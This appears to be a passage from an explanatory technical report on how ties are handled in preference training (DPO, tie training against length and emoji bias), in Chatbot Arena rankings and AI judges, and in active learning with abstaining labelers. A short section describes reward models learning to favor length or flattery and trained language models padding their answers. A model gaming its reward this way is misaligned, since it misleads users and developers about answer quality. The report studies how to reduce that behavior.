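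The other experiments don't settle the question of savings either. Chen and colleagues compared dropping and keeping ties from the same pool, which is the choice a developer faces, but they used metrics and model margins to identify the ties. Guo and colleagues kept the total at 20,000 by replacing the ties they removed with new decided pairs, which someone with a fixed budget would have to pay for. Plain DPO with an arbitrary winner for every tie is an easy baseline to beat, and of these groups only Liu, Pan and colleagues, whose method is half-win coding, set out to compare a tie-aware loss with a label of 0.5.

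Some projects from 2026 handle ties in other ways. GraphDPO arranges the answers to a prompt in layers, with equally good answers in the same layer. Work on PLC-DPO again used artificial ties, injected at rates of 5% to 30%. RENEW, a project on world models (networks that predict how an environment will change), found little consistent difference between including and excluding ties.

A direct test would collect judgments from people with a tie button, draw sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, and train on each set three times: with ties dropped, with ties coded as 0.5, and with ties given their own term in the loss. The methods could then be compared by how many judgments each needs to reach the same quality. In the information calculations for a single pair, a tie between evenly matched answers adds no information about the gap between them if the tie parameter is known. When one answer has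 four times the worth of the other, keeping ties would save about 14% of the judgments under Davidson's model and 38% under the Rao-Kupper model. A reward model also generalizes from one pair to others, so the saving in practice could be larger or smaller. The test would be affordable with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the size used in most of these experiments.

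## Can ties be added on purpose to stop a model from learning the wrong feature?

Developers can also create ties deliberately, for example by taking a good answer, changing something that shouldn't matter, such as its length or emojis, and training the model to treat the two versions as equally good. In controlled tests, this greatly reduces the model's reliance on the irrelevant feature. This method is harder to use on ordinary preference data, because someone has to make sure that the two versions are equally good.

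### How a model learns the wrong feature

Longer answers often win comparisons. Thorough answers take more words, and annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time, a reward model can be 80% accurate just by counting words, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM*. A reward model can learn to favor flattery in the same way. Rewarding length does harm when length stops being a sign of quality, for example when a language model trained on these rewards starts padding its answers.

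Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze this for DPO models whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the only features are quality and length, and subtract the loser's features from the winner's in every training pair. Write g_q and g_l for the average gaps in quality and length, and c for the average product of the two gaps. Scale both features so that their gaps have a mean square of 1. As long as reward margins stay small, training settles on these weights:

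w_quality = (2/β) · (g_q − c·g_l) / (1 − c²)

w_length = (2/β) · (g_l − c·g_q) / (1 − c²)

A model can learn a weight on length in two ways. The first is through g_l, the direct correlation between length and winning. If winners are longer on average, the first training step already raises the weight on length. The second is leakage through c. When length and quality are correlated, some of the weight that belongs on quality ends up on length, and this leaked weight can be positive or negative.

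With g_q = 0.4, g_l = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the weights are 0.33 for quality and 0.13 for length, in units of 2/β. If winners and losers had the same average length (g_l = 0), leakage alone would give length a weight of −0.27, and the model would penalize long answers.

Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on length is nonzero except in special cases where the terms cancel. In one important case, judges care only about quality, the model measures quality exactly, and length rises in proportion to quality on average. Then g_l = c·g_q, and length gets no weight. In the example, this happens at g_l = 0.2. So length mainly gets a weight when it helps to predict the winner after the model accounts for quality. That can happen because length sways the judges or because the model's measure of quality is imperfect.

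More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a larger sample only estimates g_q, g_l and c more precisely. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on pairs in which irrelevant features were correlated with quality, then tested it on pairs in which the correlation was reversed. Its accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. Real training may be less fragile. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and two other methods on tasks that included mathematics and instruction-following, and found that stronger spurious correlations often, but not always, made the models worse.

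### Ties with a random winner

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. The developer collects pairs of answers that are equal in quality but differ in irrelevant features, picks the winner of each pair at random, and adds the pairs to the ordinary DPO data. The loss function stays the same, and averaging the loss on each tied pair over its two possible labels is equivalent to half-win coding.

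Let m be the reward margin between two tied answers, which comes entirely from the irrelevant features. As with any DPO pair, a label that disagrees with the model pushes harder (negative numbers narrow the margin):

| Margin m | Push if the label agrees | Push if the label disagrees | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.98 | −0.48 |

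The average push on the margin has size ½·tanh(m/2). The push on a feature's weight is (β/2)·tanh(m/2) times the difference in that feature. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 1, this is 0.023 at m = 1 and 0.048 at m = 4, and it never exceeds 0.05. The push is zero when the model scores the two answers equally. Ties never directly push the weight on quality, because the two answers in each tie have the same quality.

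How far the weight on length shrinks depends on the number of ties and on how much the tied answers differ in length. Suppose a fraction f of the training pairs are ties, and the mean squared gap in length is v times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. The weight then falls to at most

(1 − f) / (1 − f + f·v)

of its former size. With 30% ties, this is 70% for v = 1 and 32% for v = 5. In the two-feature example, 30% ties with v = 5 lower the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.03. The weight on quality rises from 0.33 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 it would have if length weren't a feature at all.

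Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and similar details merely accompanied quality in the training data. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) report the accuracies in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*:

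| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties with little contrast in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% ties with strong contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie add the same amount of data, so the extra ten points on reversed data come from the contrast. A model that ignored the irrelevant details would score about the same on all three tests, so the trained model still relied on them somewhat.

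### Which ties are worth training on?

Models learn more from some ties than from others, so a developer with a large pool of ties may want to train on only some of them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) proposes two ways to choose which ones. Both start with a model trained only on the ordinary comparisons.

The first method estimates each tie's influence, which is how much adding that tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. Reliance here means the mean square of the part of the reward margin that comes from those features. The method starts with the tie's push on the weights, then calculates how far the weights would move, given that the ordinary data constrain some changes more than others, and how much that movement would reduce reliance. Choosing the ties with the largest influence is optimal as long as their total weight in training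 is small. With more ties, the estimates become less reliable because similar ties have overlapping effects.

A tie can also make a model rely more on the wrong features. Suppose a model gives length a weight of 2 and flattery a weight of 1, and the longer answer in a tie is the less flattering one. The model favors the longer answer, so training on the tie lowers the weight on length and raises the weight on flattery. If flattery nearly always accompanies quality in the ordinary data, those data constrain its weight only loosely. The weight on flattery might then rise by 0.05 while the weight on length falls by 0.01. The sum of the squared weights, a simple measure of reliance, would increase from 5 to 5.06. The original proof that tie training works needs an extra assumption that excludes harmful combinations of ties.

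Computing influence requires the curvature of the training loss and some way to measure reliance, which takes a lot of computation for a language model. The second method picks the ties with the largest absolute margin, which a developer can find by running the model and the reference model on each pair. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that the expected influence of a tie is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), where m is the margin. A tie with a margin of 4 has about eight times the expected influence of one with a margin of 1, although it pushes only twice as hard. A large margin also suggests that the tie pushes in a useful direction. The proof assumes that the differences between tied answers follow a bell curve and that irrelevant features vary together in the ties as they do in ordinary pairs.

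### Selected ties against random ones

Moya, Matlia and colleagues first checked the influence formula in a simulation with a weighted-sum model, 1,000 ordinary comparisons and 500 ties. They added each tie separately and refitted the model. The formula correctly predicted whether reliance would rise or fall for 99.8% of the ties, including all those it predicted would be harmful. When correlations were reversed, 100 large-margin ties gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones.

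They then trained language models on two tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. One was a new version of the hotel task, and the other used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public data set of safe and unsafe answers. They inserted blue diamond emojis into the answers, usually more in the safe one, and made ties by pairing a safe answer with a copy that had the emojis removed. The table gives accuracy when the correlation is reversed. Reliance is the mean squared margin between answers that should score equally.

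| Model and task | Accuracy, 500 random ties | Accuracy, 500 large-margin ties | Accuracy, all 2,000 ties | Reliance, random | Reliance, large-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% | 5.12 | 1.38 |
| Llama 1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% | 5.15 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% | 6.70 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3 4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% | 5.67 | 2.20 |

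Without ties, Llama's accuracy on the hotel pairs was 30.5% and its reliance was 27.4. That reliance corresponds to a typical margin of 5.2, or odds of about 190 to 1 between two equally good hotels. With 500 large-margin ties, the typical margin was 1.2, or odds of about 3 to 1.

The rule that needs less computation did about as well as the influence estimate on hotels and better on emojis with Llama. The Llama figures are averages of three runs, but the Qwen figures come from a single run. In that run, accuracy on hotels fell from 55.7% to 46.0% when the number of large-margin ties rose from 300 to 400. Selecting ties saves training time, but the developer still has to create and score the whole pool, and using all of it gave the best accuracy in every row.

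Removing a shortcut also lowers accuracy where the shortcut is useful. With all the ties, Llama's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on emoji pairs with the original correlation.

All these models started again from the base model, with the ties mixed into the data. Repairing an already trained model by continuing its training worked less well when there were many ties. On hotels, continued training with all the ties reached only 80.2% accuracy on reversed data. Although accuracy had improved, reliance was 32.8, higher than before the repair.

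### Ties between off-topic answers

Liu, Xiong and colleagues had already added ties to reward-model training in 2024, using answers to other prompts. Suppose the prompt asks for a soup recipe. A long answer about taxes and a short one about football are equally useless, so the pair counts as a tie, and the reward model learns not to favor the long one. An answer written for the soup prompt beats either of them. Adding answers from two other prompts turns one comparison into 15, six of which are ties.

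With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with the new reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 33.5%. Unlike the results of the hotel and emoji tests, these come from ordinary preference data, but they don't separate the effect of the ties from that of the added wins for on-topic answers.

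The method doesn't require a list of irrelevant features. But two off-topic answers usually differ in much more than length or format, so the theory behind tie training doesn't cover such pairs, and a tie between them may also change weights that the model needs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues also cite a 2025 method by Hyeonji Kim, Sujeong Oh and Sanghack Lee, which creates counterfactual pairs specifically to reduce length bias.

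### Who decides that two answers are equal?

In the hotel tasks, a formula determines quality, so the researchers know which hotels are equally good. With real answers, someone has to judge which are equally good, and the irrelevant feature may influence that judgment. Suppose a judge values one unit of extra length as much as 0.3 units of quality. When this judge calls two answers equal, the longer one is slightly worse. Training on these ties pushes the model's weight on length toward 0.3 times its weight on quality. This improves the model in the earlier example, whose ratio was 0.4, but a model with a ratio of 0.1 would rely on length more.

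Thornley and colleagues accept that tie training can't make a model better than the most careful judgment available. They argue that it is still safer than asking the judge which of two nearly equal answers is better, because a biased judge would tend to pick the longer one. Developers could also train on pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. This takes fewer pairs than training on ties, but it works only for features the developer can name and measure. Ties can in principle reduce reliance on any feature that differs between the answers, including ones nobody has thought of. The hotel and emoji experiments don't test this, since the researchers chose the irrelevant features themselves.

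The two answers in a tie needn't be exactly equal in quality. In a simulation, Moya and colleagues let tied answers differ slightly, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the irrelevant features, and the method still worked. A tie is more harmful when the annotator clicked without reading, because one answer may be much better and a random label then teaches the model to ignore the difference.

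Edits can cause the same problem. Shortening an answer, unlike deleting a blue diamond, may remove something of substance, such as a useful warning. Moya and colleagues give two descriptions of a hotel as an example of a tie, though one adds a detailed list of amenities. They treat the two as equally useful, but many travelers would want the list, and amenities count toward quality in the paper's own hotel task.

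Picking the ties with the largest margins could make this worse. A large margin may mean that the model relies heavily on an irrelevant feature, or that the edit damaged the answer and the model correctly scored it lower. Only the first explanation is possible in the controlled tasks, but in a pool of ordinary edited answers, the rule would tend to select failed edits too. Developers could have people check the selected pairs before training, which is a small job for 500 ties.

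## How should ties count when chatbots are ranked by votes?

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two chatbots whose names the site hides until after the vote. The visitor can then click one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" 17.0%, so more than a third of the votes had no winner. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of draws at roughly 30–40% in three public data sets from the site, so it probably counts "both are bad" votes as draws too.

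### What ranking software does with a tie

The site's original ranking counted a tie as one win and one loss for each chatbot, which is half-win coding. Chen and colleagues do the same in their own ratings and also count "both bad" as half a win for each side.

LMArena, the company that took over the site and now calls itself Arena, still uses the Bradley-Terry model because, according to its *FAQ*, the model is well proven, quick to compute and easy to extend. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* presents the open-source code behind the leaderboards, which fits either the plain model or a version that adjusts for the style of the answers. Neither version gives ties their own probability. *Arena-Rank* doesn't explain how the code turns a tie into a number, but its short example passes the votes to the fitting code without removing ties, so the package must either split or drop them.

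The word "tie" has a second meaning on the leaderboard. Arena gives every chatbot a unique rank and also shows the range of ranks it could plausibly hold given the uncertainty in the scores. Two chatbots "tie" in this sense when we can't tell from the votes which is better, even if no voter clicked the tie button.

Ranking libraries treat ties differently. Evalica counts a tie as half a win by default, while Scorio leaves ties out when it fits the Bradley-Terry model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French site Compar:IA, also uses only decisive votes.

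Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Anyone who fitted a Bradley-Terry model directly to these codes would wrongly count each "both bad" vote as a defeat for one chatbot and a win for the other. If two chatbots were equally good but the same one always received these defeats, its average score would be 0.415 instead of 0.5 at the tie and "both bad" rates that Chen and colleagues report. It would look about 60 points weaker than the other on the chess rating scale, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1.

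Whether ties count as half wins or only decisive votes are used makes far less difference to the ranking. Chen and colleagues computed ratings both ways for 129 chatbots and found a correlation of .999. But ratings with that correlation can still differ by about 4.5% of their standard deviation, or 7 points if the standard deviation is 150. In LMArena's published example, the chatbots in third to tenth place span only 32 points, so neighbors could easily swap places.

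A tie may also influence the next vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that visitors can ask a follow-up question after voting, and that two new chatbots then receive the winning answer as context. A tie leaves no winning answer to pass on. On Scale AI's rival site, the conversation continues after a tie with the answer from the chatbot the user was already talking to, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

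### When both answers are bad

Counting "both bad" as half a win for each chatbot treats the vote as evidence that the two are close, but a voter may reject both even when they aren't. In Arena's data, "tie" and "both bad" votes also follow different patterns over time.

Chen and colleagues selected 1,260,967 votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed, and tracked how the votes on each pair shifted from month to month. The share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed (−0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.22). "Both bad" votes became more common in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

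Changes in the prompts explain little of the rise, since controlling for language, topic, difficulty and length only lowers it to 1.57 points. Voters became harder to please. Among people who voted over at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month when each person's votes were compared with their own earlier ones. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. The data identify voters only by network address, and can't show whether people raised their standards or just noticed more flaws.

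If a ranking counts ties and "both bad" votes as half wins, this drift shrinks the gaps between chatbots that haven't changed. If ties stayed at 19% of the votes on those fourteen pairs, the share of votes without a winner rose from 34.5% to 42.3%. The stronger chatbot's margin would then have fallen by 12%, even if decisive votes split the same way as before. Dropping ties and "both bad" votes avoids this.

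Another solution is to give "both bad" its own probability. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, train a language model that reads a prompt and predicts how each chatbot would fare on it. In the version for Arena's four buttons, a modified Rao-Kupper model turns the predicted worths into votes:

P(i wins) = λ_i / (λ_i + θλ_j + 1)

P(j wins) = λ_j / (θλ_i + λ_j + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (λ_i + λ_j + 1)

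P(tie) = what remains

The added 1 works like a third competitor called "neither is good enough". When θ = 1 there are no ties, as in the original model. With θ = 2, the same 4-to-1 ratio of worths gives very different votes depending on how good both chatbots are:

| Worths | i wins | j wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 66% | 11% | 21% | 2% |
| 4 and 1 | 57% | 10% | 16% | 17% |
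| 0.4 and 0.1 | 25% | 5% | 3% | 67% |

In this model, a chatbot with a score of zero, and so a worth of 1, is exactly as strong as the option of rejecting both answers. A score of zero has no such meaning in the Bradley-Terry model.

That zero point moves when voters become pickier, so scores fitted to two years of votes would mix different standards. If growing pickiness lowers every worth by the same factor, the model predicts that about 40% of the additional "both bad" votes should come from ties at Arena's average vote shares. Ties would then fall by about 0.7 points a month, but the measured fall was only 0.09. Either θ rose at the same time, or the formula wrongly predicts which votes turn into rejections.

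Chen and colleagues show that a site can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged chatbots in the comparisons. They tested this on eighteen chatbots. For each one, they estimated the monthly change in "both bad" votes from pairs that didn't include it. Subtracting that change reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking every voter which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. Scale AI's form comes closer to this by replacing "tie" with "both good", though it has no button for two equally mediocre answers.

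### Tie rates that depend on the chatbots

A single tie parameter gives every pair of evenly matched chatbots the same chance of a tie. But two versions of the same chatbot may give nearly identical answers, while two equally strong chatbots from different companies may write very differently. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* therefore extends the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models with tie parameters that vary by pair, which improves the fit to Arena votes.

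With 129 chatbots there are 8,256 pairs, too many to give each its own parameter, so the framework builds each pair's parameter from a few numbers per chatbot. The simplest version is Joe's chess model, in which the tie weight for a pair is √(ν_i ν_j). Two evenly matched chatbots tie half the time if both have ν = 2, 20% of the time if both have ν = 0.5, and a third of the time if one has ν = 2 and the other has ν = 0.5.

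Such a model need not change the ranking much, since in Davidson's model the odds of a win against a loss don't depend on the tie parameter, even if that parameter differs from pair to pair. Counting each tie as half a win, by contrast, would understate the progress from one version of a chatbot to the next if the two versions often tie.

### Do draws show that two chatbots are equally good?

Counting a draw as half a win for each chatbot moves their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues doubt that this is right, because a draw may only mean that the prompt was easy. For example, a weak chatbot and a strong one will both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

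The test ran four rating systems through the votes in date order. Before each vote, each system used its current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, then updated those ratings after the vote. A second run skipped the updates after draws but still counted draws in the accuracy figures.

Two of the systems were Elo's formula and a version of the Bradley-Terry model that updates after every vote. The third, Glicko-2, also tracks how uncertain each rating is. TrueSkill, which was designed to match players on Xbox Live, tracks uncertainty too. It treats a draw as a case where the difference between the players' performances falls within a margin, much like Glenn and David's model.

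The votes came from three data sets: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots that search the web, and 30,000 on chatbots that interpret images. The table shows accuracy for the last two. The final column averages the relative change across all three data sets and two measures of accuracy, one that includes draws and one that leaves them out.

| Rating system | Search, with and without draw updates | Images, with and without draw updates | Average relative gain |
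|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9% → 45.0% | 42.8% → 45.1% | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.3% → 47.3% | 47.0% → 47.5% | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0% → 47.9% | 46.9% → 47.0% | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.9% → 46.9% | 47.2% → 47.5% | 0.5% |

Skipping draws helped in nearly every case. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come merely from making fewer updates. But the gain is small. It is half a percentage point for Bradley-Terry on image votes, and a system that always predicted a draw would already be right on 30–40% of the votes.

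To find out what causes draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the prompts of 3,000 text votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts as on others, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings made little difference, except that the draw rate was 4–11% lower in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps.

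This last finding is weaker evidence against the classical tie models than it appears, because those models also predict little change in the draw rate over the rating gaps common on the site. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the stronger chatbot won about two-thirds of the decisive votes, or odds of 2 to 1. If evenly matched chatbots draw 36% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 35% draws at those odds, and the Rao-Kupper model predicts 34%. In Davidson's model, the draw rate halves only when the odds reach about 24 to 1. Ratings that fluctuate from vote to vote also make any relation between the rating gap and the draw rate harder to detect.

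The gains in accuracy are mainly evidence against counting draws as half wins. TrueSkill, which has its own draw margin, gained least. Glicko-2 does count draws as half wins, but it gained nearly as little, which suggests that tracking uncertainty also prevents much of the harm.

Part of the gain for Elo and Bradley-Terry may also come from the step size K. Take two close chatbots under Davidson's model with a draw rate of one third. Counting draws as half wins shrinks the gap between their ratings to 67%, but shrinks the random fluctuations from individual votes only to 82%. Relative to the gap, the ratings therefore fluctuate 22% more than they would without the draws. Lowering K by a third would steady the ratings as much as leaving out the draws. Skipping votes at random can't test for this, because it changes neither the gap nor the fluctuations. Tang and colleagues describe tuning the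 draw margin but not K, so a run with a smaller K would show how much of the gain is due to the draws themselves.

Tang and colleagues recommend that future rating systems take account of the prompt, and a tie parameter that varies by prompt would do this. If one chatbot has four times the worth of another, a draw lowers the stronger one's rating by 0.21K in the Davidson version of Elo's formula when ν = 1, but by only 0.09K on an easy prompt with ν = 6, where equally good chatbots draw 75% of the time. A draw on a question about the capital of France would therefore change the ratings less than a draw on a hard programming problem. Frick and colleagues' model has a tie parameter that depends on the prompt, but Tang and colleagues didn't test a system of this kind.

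It would also help to separate ties between two good answers from ties between two bad ones. The first kind should be most common on easy prompts and the second on hard prompts, so merging them could hide a relation between ties and difficulty. Chen and colleagues found "both bad" votes somewhat less common on easy English prompts (14.7%) than overall (17.1%).

Whether to drop draws also depends on what the ranking is for. Suppose two chatbots always draw on easy prompts, which make up 60% of the total, and the stronger one wins three-quarters of the rest and loses the others. Its score is 75% if draws are dropped and 60% if each draw counts as half a win. The first figure suits a developer who wants to know which chatbot is more capable. The second is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay extra for the stronger one, because that person wouldn't notice a difference on most prompts.

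### When the voter is an AI model

Human votes take time to collect, so developers often have a language model compare the answers instead. In Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, the model chooses among five verdicts: either answer is much better, either is slightly better, or they tie. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A tie counts as half a win, and early versions counted a strong preference as three wins.

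Giving strong verdicts extra weight can matter more than how ties are treated. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 strong wins, 20 slight wins, 20 ties, 35 slight losses and 5 strong losses. If a tie counts as half a win and all verdicts have equal weight, its score is 50%. If strong verdicts are given triple weight, its score rises to 60%.

Judging each pair in both orders shows how consistent a judge is, but the result depends on how we count ties. For example, a judge might favor whichever of two equally good answers comes first by 2 to 1. If it must pick a winner, it picks the same answer both times in 44% of cases and contradicts itself in the other 56%. If it can also report ties, then under Davidson's model with ν = 1 it contradicts itself in 26% of cases, gives the same verdict both times in 31%, and reports a tie only once in the rest. Allowing ties can therefore make the same judge look more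 consistent if we count contradictions, or less consistent if we count matching verdicts. The AI judges in *MindTailor* agreed with one another less often when ties were a possible label, but that comparison counted a tie against a win as a full disagreement.

Some evaluations have no tie button. They show the judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as tied if the judge picks a different answer the second time. Half-win coding assumes two contests per comparison, which matches this setup if the judge has no order bias and its two verdicts are independent. If such a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, that answer wins both contests in 64% of cases, loses both in 4%, and ties in 32%. Its expected score is 80% (64% plus half of 32%), so half-win coding recovers the true odds of 4 to 1.

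If the judge favors the first answer by 2 to 1, ties rise to 37%, but the fitted odds fall only to 3.5 to 1. A judge that tends to repeat its first verdict produces fewer ties without changing the expected score, but its second judgment adds less information than an independent vote would.

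## Can a learner ask fewer questions if the labeler may abstain?

A learner can ask fewer questions if the labeler abstains instead of guessing. The reduction is much larger if abstentions become steadily more common near the correct answer, because the learner can then use them to locate it. But this larger reduction requires the labeler to abstain almost always on the hardest questions. Labelers don't do this in the classical models of ties, and ten human annotators didn't do it in a recent test.

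### Searching for a cut-off

Suppose a learner wants to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, such as the score at which an essay passes. It can pick any point and ask the labeler whether that point is above or below the cut-off. If the labeler is always right, repeated halving finds the cut-off to within a thousandth in nine questions, as in the earlier example.

Now suppose 20% of the answers are wrong, at random. Simple halving fails, since a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the cut-off. The learner could ask each question 15 times and take the majority answer, which gives a 96% chance of success but takes 135 questions. A better method keeps a probability for every possible position and updates all of them after each answer. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives the natural target for such methods, which is the number of bits needed to name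 the position divided by the number of bits one answer conveys. An answer that is wrong with probability p conveys

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 0.28 for p = 0.2, so nine bits take about 32 questions. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound that also includes the cost of being confident in the result. For 95% confidence it comes to roughly 38 questions here. According to *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021), known strategies match the main term of this bound.

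A labeler who is unsure 40% of the time and then guesses will be wrong 20% of the time. If the same labeler abstains when unsure, 60% of questions get an answer and every answer is correct, so the search takes 9/0.6 = 15 questions on average instead of about 38. The abstentions in this example carry no information about the cut-off and help only because they replace guesses.

### When abstentions become more common near the cut-off

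Labelers are more likely to abstain on hard cases than on easy ones. This slows the search, because the learner asks about points closer and closer to the cut-off, but the abstentions also help locate the cut-off. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the cut-off is 0.3 and the labeler answers a question about the point x with probability √|x − 0.3|. The labeler then answers 67% of questions about 0.75 and 45% of questions about 0.5. From these two rates alone, the learner can tell that the cut-off is closer to 0.5 than to 0.75.

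Their algorithm uses both the answers and the abstentions:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1, and mark the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along.
2. Ask about all three points repeatedly, recording whether the labeler answers and what the answer is.
3. Check whether the labeler answers significantly more often at one of the outer points than in the middle. If so, discard the quarter of the interval beyond that outer point.
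4. Check whether the answers at the left point mostly put it below the cut-off, or those at the right point mostly put it above. Either result also rules out the quarter beyond that point.
5. Repeat with what remains until the interval has length 2ε, and return its midpoint.

The learner keeps three quarters of the interval in each round, so reaching an error ε of 0.001 takes 22 rounds. In the example, the answer rates of 67% and 45% let the learner discard everything above 0.75.

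Yan and colleagues prove that the result is reliable if the abstention rate never falls as questions get closer to the cut-off, and answers are right at least half the time. To bound the number of questions, they need to know more about the labeler. Write Δ for the distance between a question and the cut-off. They assume that the labeler answers at least a fraction f(Δ) of questions at that distance, and that the share of wrong answers is at most

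½(1 − CΔ^β)

The exponent β describes how quickly answers become less reliable near the cut-off, and C is a constant. With C = β = 1, up to 45% of answers may be wrong at a distance of 0.1 from the cut-off, and up to 49.5% at 0.01.

The larger saving requires one more assumption, which we call steepness. The labeler must answer exactly a fraction f(Δ) of the questions at distance Δ from the cut-off, and this fraction must fall by at least some fixed proportion whenever the distance shrinks to two-thirds of its value. Two-thirds fits the algorithm because, when the cut-off is at the left end of the interval, the midpoint is two-thirds as far from it as the three-quarter point is.

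A rough calculation shows why steepness helps. At distance ε, the labeler answers a fraction of about f(ε) of the questions. The answers favor the correct side by a margin of about ε^β, and detecting this margin takes about ε^(−2β) answers, so the learner needs about ε^(−2β)/f(ε) questions. With steepness, the learner can instead compare how often the labeler answers at two points. One rate is larger than the other by a fixed proportion, so a fixed number of answers is enough to tell them apart, and collecting these takes about 1/f(ε) questions.

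| Labeler | Questions needed | If f(Δ) = Δ^α | Increase for ten times the precision, with α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate may be flat near the cut-off | ε^(−2β)/f(ε) | ε^(−α−2β) | 1,000 times |
| Abstention rate is steep | 1/f(ε) | ε^(−α) | 10 times |

These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of questions grows but don't give the total for a particular search. The upper bounds have f(ε/2) in place of f(ε). Yan and colleagues also prove that, for some labelers of each kind, no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors (in the steep case, for α up to 2). Their algorithm doesn't need f, C or β as inputs, whereas their 2015 method required the exponents in advance.

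The abstentions may be useless if their rate doesn't change steeply near the cut-off. In another of their examples, the labeler abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so the learner can't tell from the abstentions where in that range the cut-off is. It has to rely on the noisy answers, and needs about three times as many questions as it would if the labeler always answered.

Abstaining instead of guessing still helps when the steepness condition does not hold. Suppose a labeler is unsure with probability 1 − Δ^γ. If the labeler guesses when unsure, the number of questions grows like ε^(−2γ). If the labeler abstains, it grows like ε^(−γ), because every answer is right and one is enough to show which side the cut-off is on. With γ = 1, ten times the precision requires 10 times as many questions instead of 100 times as many.

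Steepness is a strong assumption. It requires the answer rate to fall by a fixed proportion each time the distance to the cut-off shrinks to two-thirds, so the rate must reach zero at the cut-off, where the labeler always abstains. A labeler who still answers 15% of the hardest questions violates the assumption.

Abstentions must also be most common at the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.3 but the labeler abstains most near 0.6, where it knows least, the algorithm may discard 0.3 and close in on 0.6. Yan and colleagues observe that a wrong label can mislead a learner but an abstention never does, which is true under their assumptions but not in this case.

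The method extends to boundaries between two classes in several dimensions. The learner finds where the boundary crosses each of many parallel lines and interpolates between those points. With two features and a boundary that is only moderately smooth, the number of lines grows like 1/ε, so the total number of questions grows like 1/ε times the number needed for a single search.

Most of the labels a learner requests are for hard cases near the boundary. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) reduces the number of labels needed by letting the learner decline to classify such cases, for a penalty slightly below the error rate of random guessing (0.49 instead of 0.5, for example). That number then grows only with a power of log(1/ε). However, only the learner can abstain in this setting, and the labeler still answers every question.

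### Labelers who never change their mind

The algorithm of Yan and colleagues can repeat a question and get a new response. This is often unrealistic, since an annotator who can't read Finnish won't be able to judge a Finnish translation the second time either. In *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019) study a labeler who either always labels a given example correctly or always declines to label it. The learner chooses from a fixed pool of examples, and declined questions count against its budget.

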